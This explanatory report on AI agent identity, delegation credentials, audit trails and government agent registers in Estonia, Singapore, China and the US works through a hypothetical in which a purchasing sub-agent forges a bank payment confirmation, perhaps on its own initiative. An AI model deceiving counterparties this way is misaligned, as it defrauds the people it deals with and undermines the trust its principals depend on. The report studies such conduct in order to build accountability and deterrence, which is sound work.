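The timber supplier has a delivery address, so it can find the joinery without any of this. But the address shows only who received the oak, not who sent the forged bank confirmation, so the joinery could claim that an outsider had used its name.

Signed messages make that defence harder to sustain. Three weeks after the sale, the supplier still has the confirmation, the sub-agent's signature on it and both credentials. The joinery's software has deleted the sub-agent, but the sub-agent's public key is still in its credential, so anyone the supplier shows the signature to can check it. The purchasing agent signed the sub-agent's credential, and the owner signed the purchasing agent's. If the joinery had traded under a PPID, perhaps to buy software, which needs no delivery address, the supplier could take the identifier to the registry and ask a court to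 order disclosure.

The chain can break in several places. The sub-agent might have uploaded the forgery through an ordinary web form, with only a browser cookie connecting the upload to the order. The engineer Sweeney asked on an internet standards mailing list for guidance on delegations in which one step uses cookies, API keys (passwords for software) or session tokens. SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?* warns that a chain running through several vendors may end at an API key rather than an accountable person.

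The chain can also break between organisations. If the purchasing agent had hired an outside negotiating service, the supplier would have to judge credentials from a company with which it might have no agreement. Even an intact chain may end at a machine with no responsible person behind it. In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) proposed anchoring identifiers to security chips, so that creating a thousand of the most trusted identities would require a thousand devices. That would make mass impersonation expensive, but human operators are "not required" in the design, so a valid identifier might lead only to a chip.

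Signatures also don't show why the sub-agent forged the document. The purchasing agent may have told it to, or it may have decided to on its own, and the difference could matter when a court considers what the joinery should have prevented. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose records that would help establish which happened. The user's system records requests and approvals, each agent records its actions and delegations, and outside services record what they carried out. A shared reference number connects the entries.

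In Kühlewind and Birkholz's example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The request passed through the traveller's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the linked records would show which agent made the mistake. In the timber case, the records would preserve the sub-agent's instructions after it was deleted. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the store to be separate from the agent, because an agent's own log is not enough to settle a dispute with a third party. They also allow each agent to run its own store, but this requires more trust in whoever operates the agent.

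### What a valid identifier proves

All the checks could succeed in the timber case and the bank confirmation would still be false.

| What the supplier checks | What a valid result proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| PPID | A registry linked the agent to a principal | Whether the registry checked the principal properly, and whether the principal can pay |
| Signature on the confirmation | Whoever sent it had the sub-agent's private key | Whether the payment happened, and whether a thief had the key |
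| Delegation credentials | The owner let the agent buy timber, and the agent passed on part of that power | Whether anyone at the joinery ordered or could have foreseen the forgery |
| Agent profile | Someone made these claims about the agent | Whether the claims are still true, or ever were |

Permissions limit what an agent can do only in systems that check them. A $40,000 spending limit blocks a larger order but doesn't prevent the agent from lying about whether the joinery has paid. The registry's check of the principal can also fail. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* warns that agents can invent identities at scale and pass verification with generated documents.

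### Identifiers and private life

Even accurate identifiers could expose a lot about the people behind agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, compares someone who visits several airline websites with someone who tells an agent to find a flight. The agent's instructions might include a medical condition, a budget, and a job interview the traveller's employer must not find out about. No single company needs all of that, but an identifier that works everywhere could let companies combine what each knows. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked activity logs could help attackers choose their victims.

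Pairwise identifiers answer part of this objection, since two shops can't recognise a customer by comparing them. The shops may still recognise the customer from a delivery address or an unusual request. If a shop contacts the registry before every sale, the registry also learns where each agent trades. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports a similar criticism of central lists from Indicio, a company that sells an alternative. Indicio says that whoever runs the list can see every booking and charge for each check, and that a system failure can cut off everyone's agents.

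Agents could avoid many of these queries by carrying signed credentials, which a shop can check without contacting the issuer. SpruceID, which also sells identity technology, suggests that banks or other regulated intermediaries could issue the credentials and identify the principal only under legal process. Shops could then accept a credential without learning the principal's name. They would still have to contact the issuer for some checks, such as whether it has cancelled a credential.

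Privacy also makes patterns of misconduct harder to see. If the joinery's agent cheated ten suppliers, each would have a different PPID for it, and they could not tell from the identifiers alone that they had dealt with the same agent. The registry could connect the ten complaints, but it would need rules on when to do so. Without them, the system would either hide repeat offenders or allow the registry to build a file on every agent's owner.

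Cloudflare has proposed anonymous credentials, which would let websites control abuse by individual users of an agent platform while protecting their privacy. These credentials may be enough to stop someone from flooding a pizza shop with requests, but a supplier trying to recover $40,000 needs to know who is responsible. A compensation system must therefore give somebody the power to reveal that person's identity.

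### Stolen and shared credentials

An identifier can also lead to the wrong person. In an example from Indicio's presentation, Sarah gives her household assistant her frequent flyer login so that it can watch fares. One night the assistant redeems 120,000 miles without her permission. Her husband may have asked it about a flight, or an intruder may have taken over the account. The airline can see only that someone used the login to redeem the miles. If it treated the login as proof of responsibility, Sarah would bear the loss in either case.

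The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has seen people share too many of their credentials with agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. One remedy, which a World Bank specialist recommended in November 2026, is to give each agent its own short-lived credential instead of the user's login. An airline, for example, could then distinguish a customer's agent from the customer, and a stolen credential would soon stop working.

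Signatures also help, because a thief who copies a credential can't use it without the private key, and a security chip can make that key very difficult to extract. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that agents buying for Visa and Mastercard customers include a single-use value in each signed request so that a thief can't resend an old one.

None of this protects Sarah if an intruder takes control of the assistant while it holds a valid key, because actions she never wanted will carry a genuine signature. A service can ask her to approve each important action. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes one such system, x401, in which the user confirms the terms biometrically and a protected key signs evidence of the approval. But too many requests would cause what NIST's Ryan Galluzzo calls "consent exhaustion", and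 when people approve everything without reading it, their approvals are poor evidence of what they wanted.

A valid credential is a reason to ask the registered person for an explanation, and that person needs a chance to show that someone else was controlling the agent. Car owners are in a similar position when a camera photographs their number plate after a theft.

### Trusted Agent Delegation

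Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026) sets out a plan, Trusted Agent Delegation, for websites that deal with agents serving many people. Cloudflare is developing it with Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID credential. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* recounts their main example, in which a personal assistant named Ezra runs errands for four clients. If one client uses Ezra to guess passwords at a bank, the bank's only option is to ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three.

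The plan gives websites four levels of user identification. At the first level, the website receives no user identifier and can judge only the agent. A session identifier covers one visit, so the website can end that visit without affecting the agent's other users. An account identifier lasts across visits, which lets the website build trust in a customer or keep refusing an abusive one. For high-risk actions, a website can require a unique identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID.

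Only some of these levels provide thin identity. An account identifier can be traced to a person if the operator has checked who its customer is. A government ID names someone, but a credential such as World ID shows only that its holder is a real human, so the supplier can't use it to find out whom to sue. An identifier that stays the same everywhere also allows the tracking that PPIDs are supposed to prevent.

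The plan relies on operators for much of its enforcement. When a website reports an abusive user, the operator must act against that user so the website does not have to block everyone who uses the agent. Cloudflare intends to require evidence that an operator can do this before listing it as verified. Its existing identification method, Web Bot Auth, lets an agent sign its requests to show which agent it is and who operates it.

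Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity have commercial reasons to promote this plan, because Cloudflare sells tools for managing agents and Tools for Humanity supplies one of the credentials. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, notes that the members of the coalition behind the plan are unnamed and that the plan's main proposals cover agents hosted away from the user's device. Cloudflare separately treats agents on people's own computers, including those built with OpenClaw, the software MJ Rathbun used.

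### Standards still in draft

The coalition plans to take its work to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's core technical standards, but has given no timetable. IETF groups are already working on related problems. One maintains OAuth, the standard behind many access tokens, and another, WIMSE, works on identities for running software. At the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, Flanagan heard the two groups discuss how to distinguish a program's identity from that of one running copy. A service that deals with a sub-agent may need to know the identity of the running copy.

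Audit records are at an earlier stage. In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* requested a session on how to connect a user's intent, the delegation chain and the resulting action across organisations. The IETF declined the request in July, though Flanagan reports that an AUDIT session took place in San Francisco. The IETF has not adopted the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz, which remains an individual draft. Drake's proposal for hardware-based identifiers expired in October.

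NIST is still deciding on baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated authority to them. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February 2026 and received around 650 responses, most of which favoured adapting existing standards over inventing new ones.

Governments face the same gap in their own services. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that a November 2026 World Bank assessment rated existing systems strong at authenticating the person who approves an action but only partly able to establish whom an agent represents. Ways to confirm that a particular action is within the agent's authority are still "to be built". The World Bank wants a record of each grant of authority showing who gave it, who received it, what it permits, whether it is still valid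 and whether the recipient may pass it on.

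## How could a register make misconduct costly?

An identifier helps the timber supplier find the joinery, but the joinery loses nothing until somebody sues. An agent register could add its own penalty. If the registrar revoked the purchasing agent's entry, and other businesses had to refuse agents without a valid entry, the agent could no longer buy timber from anyone. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues for this system by comparing it with registers governments already keep.

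### Companies, cars and lawyers

Hadfield uses "registration" to mean that a person, company, property or product cannot operate legally until a government agency knows about it. One purpose is to let the state identify whom it governs. Early states mapped plots of land and recorded who owed tax on them, and the Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE. US agencies now keep registers of cars, medical devices, pesticides and securities offerings.

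A register also makes it easier to sue. A lawsuit starts when the plaintiff delivers legal papers to the defendant, so a company must register an address and name someone to receive them. A customer can then sue the company without tracking down its shareholders. Hadfield wants the same for AI agents, whichever liability rule a country chooses. If the law holds the user or the developer responsible, the agent's entry would name that party. If the law ever lets people sue agents directly, the entry would also record what the agent owns.

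A register can also create a privilege that the state can take away. Lawyers, doctors and securities brokers must register before they practise, and they can lose their registration if they violate professional standards. If the state removed an agent from the register, its operator would lose business, as a broker would.

Registering an agent would identify someone who must answer for the harm it causes, but it wouldn't prove that the agent was safe. *Law at the Speed of AI*, which promotes its own register design, makes this point about registering companies, vehicles and ships, which doesn't prevent every harm either. The paper recommends registering an agent when somebody creates it, because registering it later would leave no record of who authorised what it had already done. Hadfield expects governments to add rules on how developers must train agents for particular work, and the registrar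 could then revoke the entries of agents that don't meet them.

### The duty to check

Revocation hurts the joinery only if suppliers refuse its orders, and a supplier that gets paid in advance has little reason to refuse. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, therefore proposed that anyone who transacts with an AI agent should have a legal duty to check that it is registered. Employers already face penalties if they don't check that a new employee may work in the country, and banks face them if they don't check that a business is registered.

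The duty makes every counterparty check for registration, which saves the state much of the inspection work. It also reaches foreign companies, because they need a valid entry to find customers in the country. Hadfield first makes this argument for AI models, whose commercial buyers would have to verify registration, and then extends it to agents. She calls the result an "off-switch" because an agent quickly loses its economic value once the registrar revokes its entry, even if its software is still running.

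A supplier that accepts orders from revoked agents gains the business that law-abiding suppliers turn away. The penalty on counterparties also limits this second-order free-riding. A fine for failing to check the register works like the penalty for members who don't contribute to a punishment pool.

The fine would have to be large if inspectors seldom discovered a breach. Suppose a supplier makes a profit of $2,000 on an order from a revoked agent, and inspectors discover 5% of such sales. The fine would have to exceed $40,000 for the average penalty per sale to be more than the profit (0.05 × $40,000 = $2,000). If inspectors could compare sales records with the register automatically and catch half of the sales, any fine above $4,000 would be enough.

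A fair duty also needs an exception for honest mistakes. An agent can pose as a human customer, and a supplier who is fooled won't know to check the register. A rule that punished every such sale would push suppliers to demand identification from people too.

### A check at every sale

If the supplier checked the joinery's agent when it opened an account and never looked again, revocation would not affect that account. Hadfield suggests that a model's buyer may need to verify its registration on an ongoing basis, potentially each time the buyer's software sends the model a request. For an agent, the equivalent is a check at every transaction:

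1. The agent sends its identifier with the order and signs both.
2. The supplier's software checks the signature and asks the register whether the entry is valid.
3. The register returns a signed answer with the time on it.
4. The supplier accepts or refuses the order and keeps the answer as proof that it checked.

A simpler method is to give the agent a credential that expires after a fixed period, so that suppliers don't need to contact the register. But if the credential lasted for another 24 hours after the agent lost its registration, an agent that places an order every minute could place 1,440 more. Suppliers could instead download a list of revoked entries every hour, which would cut the number to 60. The list also protects privacy, because the registrar never learns which customer a supplier is checking.

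The law must also define what an entry covers. Hadfield noted in 2024 that software can run in several places at once, and that an agent could "disappear" and "reconstitute" itself. She thinks the law can handle this by drawing artificial boundaries, as it does for companies, which must have a unique name and dissolve formally before they cease to exist.

### Why a private register may not be enough

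Marketplaces and payment networks could keep registers and expel agents that cheat. Hadfield accepts that private registers could develop, but points out that they can govern only their own members and the parties to a transaction. If the joinery's agent overloaded a stranger's website while looking for oak prices, the stranger would have no contract with the joinery and might not belong to the same register. An operator expelled from one private register could also join another, unless the two shared their records.

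The voluntary identification system that Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu described in AI Frontiers can trace agents whose operators have joined, but it cannot fine a supplier for dealing with an agent whose operator hasn't. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that a government could accredit a private registry instead of building its own. The government would set the standards, and the registry would have to be independent of every company that operates or deploys agents. That arrangement could meet Hadfield's objection if the duty to check came from public law and applied to everyone.

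### Werbach's three tiers

A duty to check makes it costly to stay off the register. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, concentrates on making it worthwhile to join. His scheme borrows from company law and has three tiers:

| Tier | What it requires | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The operator registers the agent | A unique identifier that makes the agent visible to the legal system |
| Standard | The entry records the agent's function, the responsible deployer, what data it may access and how autonomous it is | Legal protections, as an incentive to register |
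| Full | The operator also posts a surety bond and adopts a contract for resolving disputes | Money and a procedure ready for claims |

A surety bond guarantees that money will be available if the operator fails to meet its obligations. Werbach proposes posting the bond through a smart contract, a program that can release the money automatically when set conditions are met. The dispute contract would be a Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read.

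Werbach would persuade operators to register mainly by offering them the kind of limited liability that company owners have. Owners can lose what they invested, but creditors can't normally take their houses. To stop people from abusing this protection, a court can "pierce the veil" and make those behind a company pay, for example when they have used the company to commit fraud.

Suppose the joinery had registered its agent under such a scheme, which limited the joinery's liability to a bond of $25,000. The supplier could claim the $25,000 even though the joinery has only $6,000 in the bank. The supplier would lose the remaining $15,000 unless a court pierced the veil, which would be more likely if the owner had ordered the forgery than if the sub-agent had acted alone. At the Standard tier, which requires no bond, limited liability could leave the supplier worse off than it would be with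 no register.

Limited liability is valuable, so the threat of losing it is also a sanction. Supporters of a proposed trial in Delaware, writing in Fortune (2026), would give this protection only to participants that follow the rules. They would also set capital requirements and let officials suspend or revoke an entity's authorisation.

Werbach also expects the register to support an insurance market. Insurers could use the entries to judge how risky an agent is and offer cover, which would give more operators a reason to register. He thinks this cycle could sustain itself without a government mandate. It would probably work best on careful operators, who pay low premiums and want customers to trust them. An operator planning a fraud gains little from insurance and has good reason not to register, so voluntary registration would still need something like Hadfield's duty to check.

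The two schemes also use different technology. Werbach would keep the register on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single organisation controls it. *Law at the Speed of AI* says a conventional register is enough if the registrar signs the entries and stores copies in several places. Deterrence depends less on this choice than on what an operator loses when its entry is removed.

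### What revocation costs a fraudster

Suppose an operator could gain $5,000 by using its agent to commit fraud. There is a 40% chance that somebody will detect the fraud and the registrar will revoke the agent's entry. The operator expects to earn $40,000 from future access to the market.

If revocation ends that access for good, the expected loss is 0.4 × $40,000 = $16,000. The fraud gains only $5,000, so an operator that cares about money will not commit it. But if the operator can register a new identity for $500 and carry on, the expected loss falls to 0.4 × $500 = $200, and the fraud is profitable.

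| What happens after revocation | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Average result of the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator loses access for good | $40,000 | $16,000 | $11,000 loss |
| The operator buys a new identity for $500 | $500 | $200 | $4,800 gain |

Better detection barely helps in the second case. Even if the registrar caught every fraud, the operator would lose $500 and keep $4,500 each time. To deter the fraud at a 40% detection rate, revocation must cost the operator more than $12,500, because 0.4 × $12,500 = $5,000, the gain from each fraud.

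Economists call this the problem of cheap pseudonyms, after Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), which studied online communities where members could easily change their names. If a cheater can return as a newcomer, members have to distrust all newcomers until they prove themselves, which penalises the honest ones. Friedman and Resnick considered charging an entry fee, and also issuing each person a single name that they could not replace.

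A new identity is one way to escape a bad record, and falsifying the record is another. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 model by Pei in which traders can manipulate their records. In the model, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived traders but sometimes survives among those with medium lifespans. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether agents should be able to trade their records. If they could, a fraudster could buy an old, clean record and look more trustworthy than an honest newcomer.

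### Tying the entry to the operator

If an entry covered only the agent, the joinery could register a copy under a new name as soon as it lost the old entry. The register should therefore link every agent to its operator, so that the registrar can check the operator's history before accepting a new agent. The joinery might have to wait, post a bond or show that it had fixed the problem before registering another agent.

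*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* uses the step of linking an agent to a responsible party to offset how easily people can create agents. In its design, a sub-agent that shares its parent's connection to tools and data inherits the link automatically. An operator therefore can't escape a revocation by handing the work to such a sub-agent, and honest operators don't have to register every short-lived helper.

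Linking the entry to a company may not be enough, because companies can be cheap pseudonyms too. If forming another company and registering its agent costs $500, the fraud is as profitable as before. The registrar would need to know who controls each operator, and to look for people who hide their control behind relatives or hired directors. A bond offers some protection when those checks fail. In the example above, forfeiting a bond of more than $12,000, on top of paying $500 for a new identity, would make the fraud unprofitable.

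The link also gives honest owners a reason to supervise their agents. The joinery's owner never planned a fraud. Suppose that having an employee review payment documents costs $2,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a forgery from 20% to 2%. If a forgery has a 40% chance of being detected, and the owner would then lose $40,000 of future business, the review prevents an expected loss of $2,880 a year (0.18 × 0.4 × $40,000), which is more than it costs. If the owner could replace a revoked entry for $500, the review would save only $36 a year.

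### When the loss of an entry is too small a penalty

Even permanent revocation deters an operator only if future access is worth enough to them. The forged confirmation was worth $40,000, so at a 40% detection rate, future access would have to be worth more than $100,000 to deter someone from planning such a fraud. A nine-person joinery can still phone its timber merchant, so its agent's access is worth much less. An owner about to retire or go bankrupt may not value future access at all.

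Speed also helps the fraudster, because the registrar can revoke an operator's access only once. Suppose an agent commits ten of the $5,000 frauds before anyone acts, and each has an independent 40% chance of detection. The chance that at least one is detected is 99.4%, so the operator expects to lose about $39,760 but gains $50,000. At these figures, fraud becomes profitable with the eighth offence. Revocation therefore has to come quickly, or courts have to add damages and fines that grow with the number of victims.

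Temporary bans are fairer to operators whose agents broke a rule by accident, but they deter less. If the $40,000 of future access is spread evenly over ten years, a one-year ban costs the operator $4,000 if imposed, so its expected cost is $1,600. The ban would need to last a little over three years to outweigh a $5,000 gain. Hadfield and Koh report economic models in which erasing old records has benefits, such as stopping customers from crowding towards a few traders with long, favourable histories. A registrar could reserve long bans for deliberate fraud and let the records of minor breaches expire.

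### What a register would cost everyone else

The simplest way to make identities expensive is to charge a high entry fee. A fee of $12,500 would deter the fraudster in the example, but it would also keep many small firms from using agents. A refundable bond would burden them less, although a firm that borrowed $12,000 at 8% to post one would still pay $960 a year in interest. If the registrar can reliably recognise an operator whose agent it has already removed, it can charge little for a first entry and a lot only for a replacement. Small firms would then pay for identity checks instead, which might be expensive for a business with foreign owners or few documents.

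Checks also slow down purchases and cost the counterparties money. An extra second hardly matters for $40,000 of oak, but an agent that buys thousands of pieces of data for a fraction of a cent each might spend more on verification than on the data. Lawmakers could exempt small purchases, but a fraudster could then split a large order into hundreds of small ones. To prevent this, the exemption could depend on an agent's total spending, which someone would then have to track.

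Some of this expense may be unnecessary. Desai and Riedl (2026) say that modern software engineering already addresses several concerns about agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. They point in particular to client-server architectures, in which one program requests something and another decides how to respond. A timber merchant's server, for example, can refuse orders above a certain size or hold them until the bank confirms payment. Such checks would have stopped the forgery without a register, but they would not have warned the next merchant, whose server might have weaker ones.

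A central register also creates a single point of failure. If it went offline, suppliers could refuse every agent until it returned, which would stop honest trade, or accept every agent, which would let revoked ones back in. The second policy would give fraudsters a reason to attack the register. Synchronised copies would make an outage less likely, but they would not stop an intruder with the registrar's signing key from restoring revoked agents or removing a competitor's. A government could also misuse the power to revoke agents against an operator it disliked.

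Mistaken revocations would hurt innocent firms and weaken deterrence. If an honest operator has a 5% chance of losing access worth $40,000, its expected loss is already $2,000, so committing fraud adds $14,000 to that loss instead of $16,000. Quick revocation makes mistakes more likely because the registrar has less time to hear the operator's side. The joinery could survive a mistaken revocation by ordering its oak by telephone, but a company that used agents for all its buying and selling would have to stop trading until the registrar corrected the error.

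## Which governments are building registers of agents?

A register can deter misconduct if operators must join it and counterparties must refuse agents removed from it. Estonia, Singapore and China are each working on ways to register agents. In the United States, a senator has introduced a bill that would create a register at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. None of the four plans meets both conditions.

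| | Estonia | Singapore | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Private individuals, one agent each | Undecided | Undecided | Companies that offer agents to consumers, and users who run their own |
| What an entry contains | The person's name, ID code and legal capacity, in the October draft | Undecided; one proposal would list the responsible organisation and permitted activities | The agent's identity and capabilities, its developer and its certificates | Left largely to the FTC |
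| Compulsory? | No | No | Not so far; sensitive sectors may face separate filing rules | Yes, to use the access that large platforms must provide |
| Who checks | No one has to | Undecided | Undecided | The FTC or an approved certifier; platforms may refuse unregistered agents |
| Sanction | None | None so far | Product recalls in sensitive sectors, separate from registration | Removal from the register, and fines |
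| Status | Cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 | Technical trial, with a demonstration in October 2026 | Guidelines issued on 8 May 2026 | Bill sent to a Senate committee on 21 July 2026 |

### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced that Estonia would become the first country to create official digital identities for AI agents. According to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), people and companies could limit what their agents do, for example by allowing one agent only to view data and another to prepare payments or spend up to a fixed amount.

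Some people now give an agent access to nearly everything. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* mentions an Estonian e-resident who uses Claude to deal with the tax authority and manage bank accounts. He only occasionally enters a code in Smart-ID, an app for logging in and signing.

The bill that followed in the autumn was narrower. Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, describes the "agent code" as an additional code that people can register for themselves, so that online services can tell them apart from the software acting for them. The initial plan also let companies register agents and let one person register several, but the government dropped both options for the first stage. The joinery therefore could not register its purchasing agent, and if its owner registered the agent as an individual, the entry would name the owner instead of the business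 that owes the $40,000.

The lawyer Sten Tikerpe, in *TI-agentidele "isikukoodide" andmise eelnõu on täiesti toores*, found that the October draft did not match its explanatory memorandum. The memorandum describes a register that connects each agent's code to a person, but the draft would record only the person's name, personal identification code and any restrictions on their legal capacity. It leaves out the agent's code, and no clause gives online services access to the register. Tikerpe also could not tell whether an entry would legally establish who was behind an agent or only provide information. Vahtras said the government would revise the bill further.

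Cybernetica, a technology company that helped build Estonia's digital state, submitted 11 pages of criticism of the draft and called it dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, told ERR News that registration achieves nothing unless the agent also gets a strong tool for logging in and signing. Estonians already have such tools in their ID cards, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. Ansper argued that overall security would fall if someone gave all their powers to an agent with a weaker tool.

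Ansper also objected that the government was writing the law before it had a technical solution. Vahtras replied that the legal and technical groups were working in parallel, and that she wanted to change the law first because slow legislation often holds back innovation. Registration would be voluntary. If the technical group found that giving agents their own means of logging in and signing was impossible or too expensive, the country would have lost almost nothing.

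Her answer addresses the risk that the project fails. Ansper is also concerned that it could go ahead with weak security. Making the scheme voluntary doesn't remove that risk, because a bank that accepts a weak credential can be defrauded along with the person who chose to use it. The final law could meet the objection by requiring an agent's credential to be as secure as an ID card.

Leaving things as they are has risks too. In the ERR interview *Cybernetica arendusjuht*, Ansper said that people can already connect their ID card to the computer running an agent and give it their PIN codes, which lets the agent deal with every institution in their name. Ansper thinks a system that let people limit an agent's powers would be valuable.

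The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications wanted the law to state more clearly who is responsible for an agent's actions. Its president, Ats Albre, compared an agent to a robot vacuum cleaner that spreads a dog's mess across the floor. He said that the owner is responsible and that neither the robot nor the dog can be.

The Government Office had approved the draft by the October deadline, but no ministry had. The cabinet still approved the bill on 12 November (Teige 2026, *Estonia's Code for AI*). It is unclear whether the bill has since reached the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, as Vahtras had hoped it would by early November. A recess would leave only two more sitting weeks in 2026, according to ERR News' *Opposition stalls 2027 budget and climate law debates*.

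Even if it passes, the law would not require services to ask for an agent code. Losing a code would therefore have little effect, because the agent could go back to using its owner's ID card.

### Singapore's domain names

Singapore is testing whether the domain name system (DNS), which links names such as example.com to the computers behind them, could serve as a register of agents. According to Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents*, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, is exploring how to adapt the DNS to agents with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google. In October the four companies demonstrated a "Chain of Trust" that verifies agents' identities when they interact across independent platforms.

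Domain names could help because whoever controls a name also controls the names beneath it. If the joinery owned joinery.example, it could name its purchasing agent oak.joinery.example and publish the agent's public key there. A supplier could then use that key to check the signature on an order. An impostor would have to steal the agent's private key or take over the joinery's domain.

But the lookup would show only who controls the domain. A new domain can cost a few dollars, and many sellers check little about the buyer. A domain name is therefore a cheap pseudonym unless someone also verifies the organisation behind it.

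The DNS does offer a crude sanction. If the company that manages joinery.example suspended the domain, suppliers could no longer look up the agent's key. The joinery's website and email would also stop working, since the company can't suspend oak.joinery.example separately. The agent could still buy from any supplier that didn't check the key.

Tin Pei Ling, a member of Singapore's Parliament, has proposed a national registry of AI agents modelled on Singpass, the country's digital identity system. The registry could link each agent to an accountable organisation and to the activities it may carry out. Tin wants it to use open standards so that it could connect with other countries' systems.

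Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, described a more gradual approach, in which IMDA will learn with industry what works, build on existing infrastructure and step in only where companies can't fill a gap. "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," Lau said, adding that the government must make sure someone always does. As Biometric Update describes them, neither Tin's proposal nor Lau's approach includes a penalty for an agent's misconduct.

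The government has more control over the agents it runs itself. Its technology agency is developing GovHarness, a shared system for building and operating agents across the public service, with common guardrails and monitoring tools. An agency that controls the system an agent runs on can restrict the agent directly, even if no counterparty checks a register.

### China's guidelines

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the two government bodies that oversee economic planning and industry issued their Implementation Opinions on AI agents. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the document calls on officials to "explore" creating agent registration platforms. These would manage agents' digital identities, let people search for agents, and list what each agent can do. People could also look up an agent's developer, how it runs, which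 protocols it uses and what certificates it holds.

That list includes the developer but not the operator or principal. A timber supplier who wanted to sue either of them would have to find them through the digital identity, and the Opinions don't specify what that identity must contain.

The platforms appear in a chapter on the foundations for development, alongside plans for technical standards and an "intelligent internet" in which agents find and work with one another. Registration would help agents do business and help officials supervise them. The government has a strong interest in helping agents do business. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) refers to a national target of more than 70% adoption by 2027 for AI agents and similar applications.

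Accounts differ on whether the Opinions are binding. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, treats them as part of a move towards detailed, operational rules, which she dates to July 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), published on the State Council's website, gives the May date and calls them "implementation guidelines". The wording on registration supports Xinhua's description, because it tells the government to explore a platform but doesn't require any company to join one. The three bodies still intend to improve the supporting policies, according to Yang's *China issues guidelines to regulate, promote AI agents* (2026). A broader AI law is also some way off. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's 2026 work plan called for faster progress on legislation.

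The Opinions are firmer about sensitive sectors. The cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators are to decide where agents may operate in these sectors, and to apply measures such as filing requirements, testing and product recalls. Filing means giving officials information about a product, so it can create a compulsory record even if nobody has to join a registration platform. But the regulators must follow existing laws, regulations and standards, so a company's exact duties depend on those. The Opinions also support mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security.

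If a hospital's scheduling agent had a dangerous fault, revoking its entry would affect only that agent, while a recall could remove every copy of the product, including those that other hospitals had installed under different names. A recall would also prevent an operator from replacing a suspended agent with an identical one. But hospitals that had used the agent safely would lose it too, so a recall suits a faulty product better than it suits a single dishonest operator.

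For everyday and office uses, the Opinions rely on companies to assess their own compliance, report information and follow the rules of platforms and industry bodies. They also encourage industry organisations to set up credit evaluations, which could lead to disciplinary action for offences such as false advertising or hiding defects. Participation is voluntary, so companies with the worst records have the least reason to take part. A marketplace could give them a reason by requiring a good credit score from every seller of agents.

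Geopolitechs summarises China's approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts think people can restrain agents by limiting their computing power, credit and access, and by shutting them down. These measures work only if whoever controls the computers and accounts is willing to use them.

### Senator Warner's bill

The American plan gives a regulator the most explicit power to remove agents from the market. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). He introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, and the Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, 2026).

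The bill's stated purpose is to promote competition and make it easier for consumers to switch between online services. It would require large platforms to admit agents their users choose. A shopper on Amazon, for example, could send an independent agent instead of relying on Amazon's own assistant. Under the June draft, a platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

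In return for access, the agent's provider must register with the FTC. Someone who runs an agent only for themselves also counts as a provider. The FTC may let providers register by declaring that they comply. The FTC or an approved certifier then has up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't make clear whether the agent can operate during that time.

A certified agent is presumed to comply with its duties unless the FTC or another party rebuts this with evidence. Certifiers can't get most of their revenue from any single agent provider or large platform. They could still get all of it from the industry, so competition for customers might lead them to check agents as little as TRUSTe checked privacy policies.

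Every agent would owe its user duties like those of a trustee. It must protect the user's data, follow the user's directions and act with ordinary care. It must not enrich itself at the user's expense or use their data for advertising. It also needs the user's express permission before passing authority to an agent operated by someone else, and it must keep real-time records of what it does. But users can tell the agent to delete records, which might destroy evidence that a victim needs.

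If a provider or one of its agents violates these duties, the FTC can remove the provider from the register. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) promises a system that can "quickly curtail products that violate consumers' trust". Because the registration belongs to the provider, removing a provider could shut out all its agents, including those that served their users well. That gives providers a strong reason to supervise every agent, but it may also make the FTC reluctant to remove a popular provider.

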